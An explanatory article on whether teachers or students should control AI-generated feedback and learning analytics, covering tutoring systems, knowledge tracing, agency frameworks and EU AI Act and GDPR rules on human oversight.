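# Teacher or student control of AI-generated feedback and learning analytics

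## What is AI-generated feedback, and which powers over it can be shared out?

AI-generated feedback consists of the hints, comments, scores and next-step advice that software writes or selects for a student. Examples include a maths program flagging a wrong line of algebra and a chatbot commenting on an essay draft. Much of this feedback depends on learning analytics, which means collecting and analysing data about learners to understand and improve their learning. For 15 years, the field's professional body, the Society for Learning Analytics Research, used a definition that covered measuring, collecting, analysing and reporting such data. *Reimagining Learning Analytics* (Manly, Divjak and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with one that also includes interpretation. That seems right, since a number about a student has no meaning until a person or a rule gives it one.

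Tsai and Martinez-Maldonado's *Human-Centered Approaches to Data-Informed Feedback* describes three ways the feedback reaches people. The first is a dashboard, a screen that shows learning data to a teacher or a student. An early example, Purdue University's Course Signals, rated each student's likelihood of passing a course with a green, yellow or red light, to prompt instructors to offer support. With the second kind of tool, the teacher still writes the feedback but can reach more students. OnTask, for example, lets a teacher put together personalised emails for a very large class. The third is a fully automated agent, which sends its advice straight to the student.

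Intelligent tutoring systems belong to the automated group. They set problems, track a student's skills and give step-by-step hints. *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving* (Borchers, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in detail, an open-source tutor for linear equations called Lynnette. The student types each line of working, and the software checks whether the line is algebraically valid and whether it brings her closer to isolating x. It flags a bad line immediately. Lynnette also offers on-demand help, which appears only when the student asks for it. The hints start with general strategy and become more specific. Some tutors add just-in-time hints, which appear without a request when the software detects that a student is struggling.

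Studies of these tutors report differences between groups' test scores in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around the average. Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, pooled 18 US school studies and found an average gain of 0.271 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. Earlier reviews found larger gains, up to 0.76 SD for step-by-step tutors, but the comparison students in the review with the highest figure mostly read a text and solved problems without feedback. These studies all compared students who had the software with students who had ordinary teaching, other materials or no tutoring, so their averages can't settle whether the teacher or the student should control the hints.

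### From a wrong line of algebra to a hint

Suppose a 14-year-old working alone on a tutor like Lynnette fails three equations in a row, each time at the first line. Given 3x + 5 = 20, she types 3x = 25. Given 2x + 7 = 15, she types 2x = 22. Given 4x + 3 = 19, she types 4x = 22 and gives up.

First the software captures data. Lynnette's log records an anonymous student number, the problem, the step, the skill involved, the time and the outcome (correct, incorrect or hint). It does not include the student's scratch paper or the question she whispered to a neighbour.

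Next a model infers what she knows. A common method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which, as *StanBKT* (2026) explains, estimates the probability that a student has mastered a skill from the sequence of her answers. That probability is the mastery estimate. The method allows for misleading answers: a student who has the skill may slip, with probability s, and a student who lacks it may guess correctly, with probability g. If the estimate before a wrong answer is p, Bayes' rule gives the estimate after it:

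p′ = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·(1 − g)]

The model then adds the chance t that she learned the skill from the attempt, so the estimate for her next attempt is p′ + (1 − p′)·t. With made-up but reasonable values (p = 0.5 at the start, s = 0.1, g = 0.2, t = 0.1), her three errors lower the estimate from 0.50 to 0.20, then 0.13, then 0.12. Three correct first lines in a row would raise it to 0.95, a common cutoff for "mastered".

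The cutoff determines when she may stop practising and move on. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, found that the same cutoff leads to very different decisions under different models. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates a hidden state of mastery, while the neural models they tested estimate the chance that the next answer will be right, so a score of 0.95 means different things in the two. Stricter cutoffs did not reliably narrow gaps in performance, and students with stronger prior knowledge could advance up to 3.26 times as often as weaker ones. Whoever sets the cutoff usually never meets the students, but still has some control over when each of them moves on.

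The estimate also gives little indication of why she failed. She may think that a number keeps its sign when it crosses the equals sign, or she may be tired or guessing. Timing is an ambiguous clue. Borchers, Zhang and colleagues analysed logs from 794 students in six US schools, adjusting for the difficulty of each skill. Among students who started out strong, those who took longer per step tended to learn more from each step. Among weaker students the relation was flat or slightly negative, which would fit idling or unproductive struggle. These are correlations over one or two lessons, so they cannot show what any single pause meant, but they do show that interpreting all students' pauses by the same rule would misjudge many of them.

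Then comes the message, which the software either chooses or writes. Eedi, a British maths platform, shows the choosing kind clearly. It has more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, and its makers have tied each wrong option to a particular misconception, so a wrong click points to a likely diagnosis. In the trial that *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes, a wrong answer automatically triggered either a prewritten hint or an interactive tutoring session, where the replies take shape during the conversation. The students in both groups got help because a rule fired. That trial compares two kinds of help under the same system-controlled start, and it cannot tell us what happens when students or teachers do the starting. (Eedi students can also request a chat with a human tutor, a start that belongs to them.)

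The person who then receives the message is not always the one who acts on it. *Closing the loop* (2022) describes three possibilities once software has detected a pattern: the learner gets the information and decides what to do, the teacher does, or the learning environment adapts by itself. The article opens with an example of the third going wrong. An online course mistakenly flags a student as having missed a point and makes her repeat a section she had understood, and she loses trust in the system or the will to continue. In the 14-year-old's case, she might read a hint and subtract 5 from both sides, her teacher might walk over, or the program might give her ten more equations of the same type. Whatever happens produces new data, and the loop begins again.

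### The four powers

Control over this loop is really several kinds of control, and different people can hold them.

The power to start is the power to decide whether and when feedback or help is given. Giving students this power assumes they have some skill at self-regulated learning (planning, monitoring and adjusting their own learning), because they have to notice they are stuck before they can usefully ask for help. Many students don't manage this. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) describes students who repeatedly request hints without engaging with the problem, and others who refuse hints when they need them.

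The power to stop means refusing, pausing or switching off the feedback or the data collection behind it. Closing a hint window affects only that message, while switching off the log stops data capture and so affects every later step that uses the data. A program can easily allow one without the other.

The power to interpret is the power to see the data and decide what they mean about a student. It applies at the inference step and whenever a person looks at the result. Tsai and Martinez-Maldonado think teachers are best placed to judge whether a pattern fits the lesson's purpose, while students are best placed to judge whether the data represent their learning accurately and to fill in what went unrecorded. The 14-year-old's teacher may know that the student missed Tuesday's lesson, but only the student knows that she was copying the first equation from the wrong line.

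The power to override is the power to change or reject the system's estimate ("she does know this"), its message ("that hint is wrong") or its action ("skip these ten problems"). Unlike stopping, overriding usually puts something else in place of the rejected item. Students must see the estimate before they can override it. An open learner model is a display built to show them the system's estimate of their knowledge, and it sometimes lets them contest it.

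Teachers may have a power over AI-generated feedback but lack the time to use it. *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026) reports on a dashboard that shows instructors how students put scrambled lines of code into order, with an AI analysis of their difficulties. One instructor found the analysis a useful starting point, but wanted to look at the students' own attempts before deciding on any feedback. The instructor also said there probably wouldn't be time to go through every student in so large a class. This is one person's account, but other teachers of large classes face the same shortage of time. A teacher with 200 students and the right to interpret all their data will in practice accept most of the software's conclusions.

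### Authority over decisions

*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) is the fullest attempt to make this kind of analysis systematic. It proposes an Agency Allocation Framework for large-scale learning software, which defines agency as authority over decisions that matter for learning, meaning who can initiate, veto or override an action. Under this definition, a student's agency lies in the arrangement around her, whereas educational writing usually treats it as her own capacity to act intentionally and make choices. Initiating, vetoing and overriding match the powers to start, stop and override. The framework treats interpretation separately, as a matter of evidence.

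They wanted such a definition because the usual evidence is poor. Researchers often infer agency from engagement, meaning clicks, time on task, persistence and completion, since software records these easily. But a student can click, answer and persist for an hour while controlling very little, because an algorithm picks every problem and times every hint. Another student may look disengaged when she delays an assignment for good strategic reasons. A high number of hint requests could mean that a student is gaming the software, that the help is working, or that the program has taught her to rely on it. Asking students doesn't fully solve the problem, because the control they feel they have may not match what the logs record. When the three authors searched the proceedings of the Learning at Scale conference for work on learner agency and related ideas, they found ten relevant papers, none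 of which measured agency as something distinct.

Researchers work through the framework's five steps for one decision at a time. For the moment after the third failed equation, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. Specify the decision. Here it is what happens next, now that she is stuck.
2. Identify who takes part and with what authority. She can ask for a hint, try again or give up. The software's rules determine when hints are available and whether one appears unasked. Her teacher may have capped the number of hints, and the school chose the program.
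3. Describe the choice architecture, meaning the way the design arranges her options. A hint that pops up by default pushes her towards accepting it, while a button leaves the move to her. It also matters whether she can refuse or delay the hint. Asking a friend or opening the textbook does not appear among the options at all.
4. State the evidence and who is accountable. The log shows the errors and the timing. It doesn't show whether she felt free to refuse help. Somebody should also answer for the consequences if the estimate of 0.12 is wrong.
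5. Set the time over which to judge the result. By the end of the lesson, an automatic hint will probably look like a success, because she finishes the problem. By the end of the term the question is whether she can solve equations without hints, and whether she can tell when she needs one.

The fifth step can reverse a verdict, which is perhaps the best reason to do the exercise. Two people who disagree about automatic hints may be considering different dates.

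*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) draws on the psychologist Garvin Brod, who defines agency differently, as the capacity to make good decisions and carry them out. Having choices is not enough. By this definition, a student who controls the hint button but misuses it has little agency, whereas under the framework she has authority and uses it badly. The framework's definition is easier to use for deciding how to divide control, because researchers can tell from the software's design who has authority before any student uses it. Whether people use their authority well needs separate evidence. The framework is also a proposal with one worked example, and nobody has yet shown that two researchers applying it to the same software would agree.

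### Three ways to divide the powers

The teacher or tutor holds most of the four powers in a teacher-led design, and the student holds most of them in a student-led design. Under system control, decisions follow the software's own rules, within limits its makers set. The table shows how each arrangement would work for the three failed equations.

| Power | Teacher-led | Student-led | System control |
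|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The teacher sees an alert on a dashboard and sends a hint | The student presses the hint button | A rule sends a hint after the third error |
| Stop | The teacher turns hints off for the lesson | The student closes the hint or pauses the logging | Help ends when the estimate passes the cutoff |
| Interpret | The teacher reads the working and decides what went wrong | The student sees the estimate and judges whether it is fair | The model's estimate stands |
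| Override | The teacher rewrites the hint or changes the next problem | The student rejects the hint or picks another problem | Nobody in the classroom; the makers can change the rules |

Real products mix these types. Lynnette lets the student request hints but shows error messages automatically, and some versions use an estimate of her mastery to select her next problem. More automation also does not always mean less human control. Software can write every hint and still leave the student free to refuse them all, which is why some researchers chart human control and automation on separate axes.

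### Which human?

The table lists both teachers and students as humans in control. Much writing about AI in education recommends only that a human stay in charge. That advice works when the alternative is a machine acting alone, but it gives no guidance when the teacher and the student want different things.

Teachers and students may want different things from the same software. *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education*, by Holstein, Aleven and Rummel, describes classrooms where tutoring software holds each student on a topic until she masters it. Teachers are under pressure to keep the class on schedule, so they often move slower students forward by hand, sometimes knowing that this may harm their learning. Suppose a teacher does this to a 14-year-old on Thursday because the next unit starts on Friday. By most definitions, human control has worked, yet the student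 may have wanted the extra day of practice that the software would have given her. In another case, she may want to click through the hints and be finished, while her teacher insists that she try each problem first. Holstein and colleagues don't conclude that the software's rule should take precedence in such conflicts. Teachers know things about their classrooms that the software cannot detect, and the paper suggests that future systems might help them decide when moving a student ahead does the least harm.

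Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, a report on a 2025 workshop by 15 authors from several disciplines. They accept that oversight of AI can support people's agency, but warn that it can also constrain it through excessive monitoring and rigid rules. A teacher can hardly supervise a student's AI feedback without watching the student. The workshop participants also discussed building norms into educational AI but could not settle, among other questions, whose values should prevail. Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec concentrate on learners in their framework, and leave to future work the related question of how teachers, families and students negotiate control among themselves.

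European law in effect gives oversight of high-risk AI systems in schools to teachers rather than students. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's rule on human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, decline to use the system, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. That is close to three of the four powers, with starting partly covered by the right not to use the system. Under the rule on the Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system, here the school, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which fits a teacher far better than a 14-year-old. The same article requires the school to inform people, including students, when a high-risk system makes or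 assists decisions about them.

These rules will apply to education from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They will not cover all feedback. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, a pronunciation tool that only helps students practise is not high-risk, but a learning assistant is if a teacher uses its reports in setting grades, even though it also gives students ordinary advice on how to improve. By that logic, feedback on the three failed equations is outside the high-risk rules as long as the equations remain practice, but the rules would apply if the school adopted a tutor whose reports were meant to count towards the grade.

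## What are the arguments for teacher control and for student control?

The European rules give oversight of high-stakes systems to someone in a role much like a teacher's. Most AI-generated feedback has lower stakes, and education writers disagree over who should control it. Both sides rely partly on values and partly on factual claims that a study could test. Writing out each side's premises makes it easier to tell the values from the factual claims.

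### The case for teacher control

1. Teachers know more than students about the subject and how people learn it, and more than the software about the child. (Factual)
2. Only the teacher can see how the whole class is doing. (Factual)
3. Students often misjudge what help they need. (Factual)
4. The teacher answers for any harm the feedback does. (Factual, a matter of law)
5. Control should go to whoever will decide best for the student's learning and will answer for the result. (Value)

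Therefore the teacher should hold most of the four powers.

Few researchers would defend the conclusion when it is stated so bluntly, but the premises have serious support. Holstein and colleagues' point about teachers' knowledge of their own classrooms supports the first. Probably the best-known criticism of students' judgement is *Do Learners Really Know Best?* (2013), in which the psychologists Paul Kirschner and Jeroen van Merriënboer treated the self-educating learner as an urban legend.

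The least controversial of these premises is that teachers know more. An experienced teacher has often seen the mistake made by the 14-year-old who turned 3x + 5 = 20 into 3x = 25, and may remember telling this class on Monday to "change side, change sign". The software has only the wrong line, and the student probably wouldn't have written it if she understood what was wrong. But knowing more doesn't by itself give someone the right to decide. A doctor knows more than her patient about a treatment and still needs the patient's consent. By that analogy, the student should listen to her teacher's diagnosis but could still make the final decision. The analogy is weak for a 14-year-old, who is at school partly because adults think her judgement needs developing and who can't opt out of algebra, but it is much stronger for a 25-year-old master's student. So the argument from knowledge should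 get weaker as students get older, even where the gap in knowledge stays the same.

The view of the whole class matters because one student's work doesn't reveal some problems. If 19 of 28 students get the first line wrong in the same way, the most likely cause is the lesson, and the teacher should probably explain it again instead of letting the software send 19 hints. The class view also helps her choose whom to visit in the next ten minutes. The University of Oulu's *Giving children agency in an era of artificial intelligence* supports a role for teachers. It takes the view that AI does more for students' control of their own learning when it assists teachers, for instance through dashboards, than when it takes over as each student's tutor. But it compares teacher-led control with system control, so it doesn't count against giving control to students. Seeing the class also requires only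 the power to interpret, so a teacher can have a dashboard covering all 28 students while each student keeps her own hint button. The class view can work against a student, as when a teacher moves slower students on because the next unit starts on Friday.

The claim about students' judgement probably matters most in practice. Many students do misuse hints, but the argument needs evidence that they judge worse than whoever would decide for them. Teachers misjudge too, particularly when they see each student for only a minute or two, and much of the research compares students' choices with a software rule rather than with teachers' decisions. A fairer test would give two groups the same hints and let students decide when they arrive in one group and teachers in the other. Even if the teachers' group clearly did better on average, some students in the other group would have judged well.

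A good deal depends on the value premise. Two people could agree on every fact in the list and still disagree about whether the teacher or the student decides best, if one cares about Friday's test and the other cares about whether the student can study alone at 20.

### The case for student control

1. The feedback, and the data behind it, are about the student. (Factual)
2. People should have a say in judgements about themselves. (Value)
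3. Students learn to regulate their own learning by making real decisions about it. (Factual)
4. Teachers are too few and too slow to decide about every piece of feedback. (Factual)
5. Students hide mistakes, or avoid asking for help, when they know a teacher is watching. (Factual)
6. Schools should produce people who can learn without supervision. (Value)

Therefore the student should hold most of the four powers.

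The case for student control is older than the software. The American philosopher John Dewey held that education has no goal beyond further growth, which makes a learner's ability to go on learning more important than any particular result. Within learning analytics, Sharon Slade and Paul Prinsloo are well known for describing the collection of student data as surveillance and for asking researchers to treat students as agents. Wayne Holmes, a prominent critic of AI in education, argued in a report for the Council of Europe that almost all AI tools for education put remembering ahead of thinking, and so undermine learners' agency. He stands by the claim but concedes that such claims are easy to make and that people rarely explain them in detail.

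One argument for student control is that feedback belongs to the student because it is about her. A driving test is also about the candidate, but she shouldn't mark it herself, because other people rely on the result. The fact that a judgement is about the student therefore supports her right to see it, answer it and have it corrected, but not a right to make it. This objection works less well for practice. If only the student will ever use the estimate of 0.12 that followed her three failed equations, it is hard to say whose interests would suffer if she ignored it.

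According to the argument from practice, a student who never decides when to ask for help won't learn when to ask. Borchers and colleagues point out that this loss could easily go undetected in the usual evidence. Experiments show that individualised, adaptive feedback on writing produces medium-sized gains in students' later writing, but a better text doesn't show that the student weighed the suggestions, since she may have accepted them all. To test the premise, researchers would have to switch the software off after a term and see which students could still tell when they were stuck.

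People who favour teacher control can accept all of this and reply that practice needs supervision, just as a learner driver steers while the instructor has a second brake. Borchers and colleagues propose a similar approach called bounded agency, which gives students a few decisions that they can understand and that have consequences, shows them the trade-offs, and lets them reverse a choice where possible. Our 14-year-old might choose between a hint, a worked example and another attempt, but couldn't skip the topic. This seems a sensible compromise for school-age students, but a teacher or designer still has to choose which decisions students may take and when to add more.

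Software might supervise students instead of a teacher. Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, studied ChatWise, a browser extension that comments on how a student is using ChatGPT and prompts her to plan, check and reflect. In a workshop, 18 students tried it on programming and academic writing and then designed improvements. They argue that a system that decides when, how and why a student should reflect takes over part of the agency it was meant to protect. The students' reflections and designs revealed a conflict between intervening quickly and leaving students room to regulate themselves, and another between having the system adapt to the student and letting her control it. Timing is also difficult, because in an earlier study of ChatWise, students were often less willing to engage with its advice once ChatGPT had given them a finished answer. No teacher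 had any control in this workshop. Its purpose was to find design problems, so it cannot show whether students learn more with ChatWise or without it.

In a 50-minute lesson with 28 students, a teacher who did nothing else could give each of them about 107 seconds, whereas tutoring software such as Lynnette flags a wrong line at once. There are too few teachers to start every hint, but a rule in the software could start hints as quickly as students could. The case for student control therefore needs separate evidence that students time their requests better than the rule does. Viberg and colleagues warn that pressure to cut costs may push institutions towards full automation in place of human decisions, in which case neither teachers nor students would gain. They also describe a better outcome, in which software writes the feedback and teachers use the time saved to help students make sense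 of it.

The remaining worry is that students may work differently when they are watched. A student who thinks her teacher will read every attempt may copy a neighbour's first line before typing anything, or avoid the hint button because pressing it looks weak. The log would then show fewer errors and less learning. This factual claim is plausible but needs its own test. Researchers could tell half of a class that the teacher sees every attempt and the other half that she sees only finished problems, then compare hint requests and first errors. Both groups would have the power to start, and would differ only in how much the teacher could interpret. Even a large effect would have to be weighed against a drawback of privacy, which is that a teacher can't help with a mistake she never sees. Showing her the common errors in the class without names would keep some of the benefit, but not for the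 one student who is badly lost.

### Agency is more than having a choice

People on both sides often use the word "agency", but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Cathcart, Priestley and colleagues (2026), in *Unravelling agency*, reviewed its use in educational research, policy and practice and found that writers often define it ambiguously. A common mistake is to equate a student's agency with the number of choices she has. Garvin Brod, whose definition of agency requires good decisions, objected to this in the title of a 2026 article, *Agency does not equal choice*.

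An article in the teachers' magazine Tes gives the example of a child who is allowed to study aeroplanes instead of dinosaurs. The choice may well motivate him, but it doesn't show him what he needs to do to understand aviation. He may still have no idea how to read a difficult page, check his understanding or decide when to stop. Similarly, a choice of three AI hints may not help a student who can't tell which one addresses her problem.

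Some evidence suggests that giving students more choice does not always help them learn more. Borchers and colleagues describe an experiment by Xie and others in an online course on the programming language Python. The experiment compared three versions of the course: a lot of choice with information to guide it, a lot of choice without that information, and little choice with it. Students with more choice and more information were more engaged and motivated but did not learn more, which the experimenters attributed to the burden of making so many decisions. The experiment did not compare student control with teacher control.

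Age seems to matter too. *Sensitivity to the Instrumental Value of Choice Increases Across Development* reports two experiments, with 92 participants aged 10 to 25 and 150 aged 8 to 25, in which people decided whether to make a choice themselves. Participants of all ages tended to overvalue choosing. They also chose for themselves more often when doing so was more useful, and this sensitivity grew with age. The experiments used a laboratory task about rewards, which is very different from schoolwork. Still, they suggest that students' wish for control is a poor guide to how much control would help them, especially when they are young.

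Brod's distinction complicates the arguments for both student and teacher control. A hint button and an off switch don't by themselves show that student control has succeeded. Students' bad decisions are only limited evidence for teacher control, because students presumably have to develop the capacity to decide well, and they have little chance to do so if they have no decisions to make. On Brod's definition, an override button also gives a teacher very little agency if she has no time to read the work.

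### What student autonomy would require

Some German philosophers of education would say that students might not be in charge even if a university gave them all four powers. Weydner-Volkmann and Bär (2024) set out this criticism and then try to answer it in their *Journal of Learning Analytics* article, *Student Autonomy and Learning Analytics*.

The criticism starts from a comparison with a device such as an air conditioner, which regulates itself by measuring the room's temperature and acting on the difference from a target. A student who sees on her dashboard that she is behind and works harder is doing much the same, towards a target that somebody else set. Letting her set the target may not help. She may choose high grades and a quick degree because everyone around her rewards them, and so end up enforcing the institution's wishes on herself. Student-led control could then be an indirect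 form of institutional control.

Weydner-Volkmann and Bär accept the danger but think the critics ask for something impossible. Nobody learns free of outside demands, and the objection would apply to any feedback, including a teacher's. They follow the philosopher Beate Rössler, who considers a person autonomous when she can deal with such demands, and with her own mixed feelings about them, in a self-determined way. To do that, she needs realistic options and reliable information, and good feedback can supply both. Even an alarming message about a student's chances need not reduce her autonomy if she can understand what it means in her situation, see more than one way to respond, and weigh those responses by her own preferences.

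They also borrow a scheme from the education researcher Gabi Reinmann, in which students organise their own learning at three levels. At the first, students manage their attention and motivation and decide when to stop. At the second, they use whatever leeway the institution allows, for example in choosing courses or types of exam. At the third, they try to reconcile their own goals with what others expect of them. Control over hints belongs almost entirely to the first level, so a student could have full control over her feedback and still have no influence over what the course is for.

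They therefore advise designers to let students set their own goals and timeframes, and to adapt the feedback to those choices. The software should show several routes to a goal instead of naming one as the best. It should also state its limitations next to the feedback, where students will notice them, as the writing tool AcaWriter does when it warns users that a text it has analysed may be "beautifully crafted nonsense". The researchers would generally have students opt in to interventions such as warnings, because every intervention adds a constraint. But they accept that an opt-out design can be justified where it keeps a student learning, even if the student learns somewhere else.

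This account of what control is for seems to me more convincing than either list of premises, because it explains why a student might want her teacher's view and still object to her teacher's veto. But the advice is philosophical and untested. It assumes adults at German universities, many of whom can choose their courses, while a 14-year-old in a compulsory maths class has much less choice. It also leaves open how to divide the powers when a teacher and a student disagree.

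### Does responsibility give teachers a right to control?

The remaining argument for teacher control is that teachers are held responsible for harm. It rests on a claim about the law and on the principle that whoever is responsible for an outcome should be able to control it. The principle is attractive, but it can also justify reducing teachers' responsibility. In the version that Viberg and colleagues cite as one condition for meaningful oversight, people's responsibilities should match their actual capacity for control. If a teacher can't realistically check the hints given to 200 students, a school can meet this condition by giving her more control or by holding her responsible for less.

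Responsibility also does not make someone good at overseeing software. *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI* (Viberg, Poquet and colleagues, 2025) applies to education four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and others proposed. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. A tired teacher may have the power to override the software but not meet the other three conditions. A student may be better able to recognise a risk because she knows what she was thinking, but less motivated to oversee the software properly if she wants the exercise to be over.

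The European Union's AI Act spreads responsibility across several parties. Article 14 mainly requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to override or halt it, understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Under Article 26, the deployer, here the school, must assign competent overseers, follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An individual teacher becomes involved when the school assigns her to oversee the system. So the Act supports a trained adult's control over high-stakes decisions, but it doesn't say that the teacher is personally liable for them. National law largely determines whether a court would make anyone pay for the harm.

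The Act instead gives students a right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when a school bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require the school to explain clearly what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This gives her some power to interpret the result after the decision is made, but no power to change it.

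The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to that. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. If software alone refused a student a place on a course, she could use Article 22 to have a human review her case, though the reviewer would then make the decision.

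Teacher control can remove a student's right under Article 22. If a teacher genuinely considers the output and makes up her own mind, the decision is no longer solely automated and the right doesn't apply. Article 86 partly fills the gap, since it covers decisions that people make with AI's help. A teacher who merely clicks "approve" probably doesn't count as a decision-maker. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a school that used a mastery estimate to decide who enters the advanced class.

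### Is everyday feedback covered?

These high-stakes rules matter little in the case of the three failed equations unless the tutor counts as high-risk, and people disagree about whether it does under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers admission to courses, decisions about the level of education a person should receive, the detection of cheating in tests, and the evaluation of learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". Read literally, the last item describes an intelligent tutoring system rather well. In their editorial, Viberg and colleagues interpret the Act broadly, as putting most AI-mediated learning tools in the high-risk class.

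In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the European Commission interprets the list more narrowly. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, a tool such as a language-learning app falls outside the high-risk class because it doesn't lead to accreditation. The Commission's distinction between practice and grading is a better guide than that example for an AI maths tutor in a school, where the course does lead to a qualification. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

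The most reasonable reading for now is that the high-risk rules cover grading and placement but not ordinary hints and comments on ungraded work. Mastery cutoffs are harder to classify. A cutoff that gives a student three more equations is assigning practice, but if the same cutoff keeps her out of the next unit for a month, it starts to resemble a decision about the level of education she may have. Article 22 of the GDPR leads to a similar division because a single hint has no legal or comparably significant effect, though the GDPR's general rules on personal data still apply to the log behind the hint.

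Timing also limits the protection. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for education were due to start. Its effect on the right to an explanation in Article 86 is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new timetable as applying to chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems have been postponed, so a school could plausibly refuse a student's request for an explanation until the end of 2027.

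Other parts of the Act still apply, including the bans on certain practices and the transparency duties that began in August, according to the law firm Steptoe. One ban covers software that infers students' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices. Except for medical and safety reasons, the Act therefore does not allow teachers, students or software to make this kind of inference. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the duty to support AI literacy also remains, but it covers staff and others who operate AI on the school's behalf, not students who only receive feedback.

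| Rule | Whom it empowers or protects | In force in December 2026? | Covers ungraded practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Student: human review of significant automated decisions | Yes, since May 2018 | No, in ordinary cases |
| AI Act, ban on emotion recognition | Student: protection from the inference | Yes, since February 2025 | Yes |
| AI Act, AI literacy | Teacher: support from the school | Yes, since February 2025 | Yes |
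| AI Act, notice that a chatbot is an AI | Student: information | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseer, usually a teacher: override and halt | No, from 2 December 2027 | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Student: explanation of significant decisions | On paper, with doubtful effect | No |

European law supports the argument from responsibility for grades and placement, but gives it very little support for hints. For everyday feedback, the law currently leaves schools and software companies to decide almost entirely how to divide control between teachers and students.

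For the rest, the Commission has revised its guidelines on the ethical use of AI and data in teaching, which Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* describes as non-binding support for teachers, school leaders and education authorities. England also relies on guidance, but much of it is aimed at product suppliers. In its product safety standards for generative AI, the Department for Education expects suppliers to record what pupils type and what the software replies, and to alert staff to harmful content or signs that a child may be in danger. These expectations apply whether or not the work counts towards a grade. An English pupil practising equations with a chatbot may therefore have more adult protection than the EU's high-risk rules would give her, but less room to make mistakes in private.

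## How do existing systems divide control between teachers and students?

The law leaves everyday feedback largely to schools and software makers, so the design of the software mostly determines who controls what. Researchers who compare designs often use a chart by Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. The chart is good for comparing people with machines, but it has only one place for "the human", so it doesn't separate teachers from students.

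### Shneiderman's chart

Engineers used to rank automated systems on a single scale, on which more automation always meant less human control. The best-known version, by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time, and at level 10 it decides everything and acts without human input.

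Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that designers often do not have to choose between human control and automation. A surgical robot, for example, automates a good deal but lets a surgeon cut more precisely in places that are hard to reach. Shneiderman therefore put human control and computer automation on separate axes, creating four quadrants. He recommended that designers usually aim for high levels of both, with some exceptions. An airbag has to act before anyone could approve it. Piano playing belongs at high control and low automation because people play partly to get better at it, and a machine playing for them would defeat that purpose.

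In *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues used the chart to sort 108 papers published between 2012 and late 2023. Each paper described a learning analytics or educational AI system and a study that involved people such as students or teachers. The reviewers also recorded whether those people had actively influenced the design or only taken part, for example as test users.

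| Human control | Automation | Shneiderman's examples | Examples in education | Share of papers | Share with active involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps | Fixed reports that students can only read | 12% | 6% |
| High | Low | Cycling, piano playing | Dashboards that users set up themselves | 32% | 13% |
| Low | High | Airbags, pacemakers | Automated grading | 10% | 4% |
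| High | High | Surgical robots | Tools whose AI recommendations a person can accept or reject | 47% | 28% |

Both columns show percentages of all 108 papers. People actively influenced the design in about 60% of the papers in the last row, compared with about 40% of the papers on automated systems with little human control.

Of the papers reviewed, 79% describe systems with high human control. The reviewers kept papers that involved the people concerned and left out those that only improved an algorithm, so the figure describes research with human-centred aims and probably overstates how much control people have over the products that schools buy. Helping to design a tool is also different from controlling it in use. A teacher might spend a year advising on a dashboard and still be unable to correct what it displays.

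### Which human does the chart count?

The chart does not separate teacher control from student control. Alfredo and colleagues classified a system as having high human control if either teachers or learners had that control, so the last row includes both tools that let teachers reject the AI's suggestions and tools that recommend learning materials to students.

One of the reviewers' examples, ZoomSense, shows that a rating of high human control can obscure who has that control. An early version of this system, which analyses online group meetings, was highly automated and gave people little control. Its developers later added a dashboard that teachers could query, and the reviewers counted the new version as high in human control. The change the reviewers describe gave control to teachers, while the students in the meetings were still being monitored. In a study of such monitoring, half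 of the students felt more motivated and the other half felt intense pressure and discomfort.

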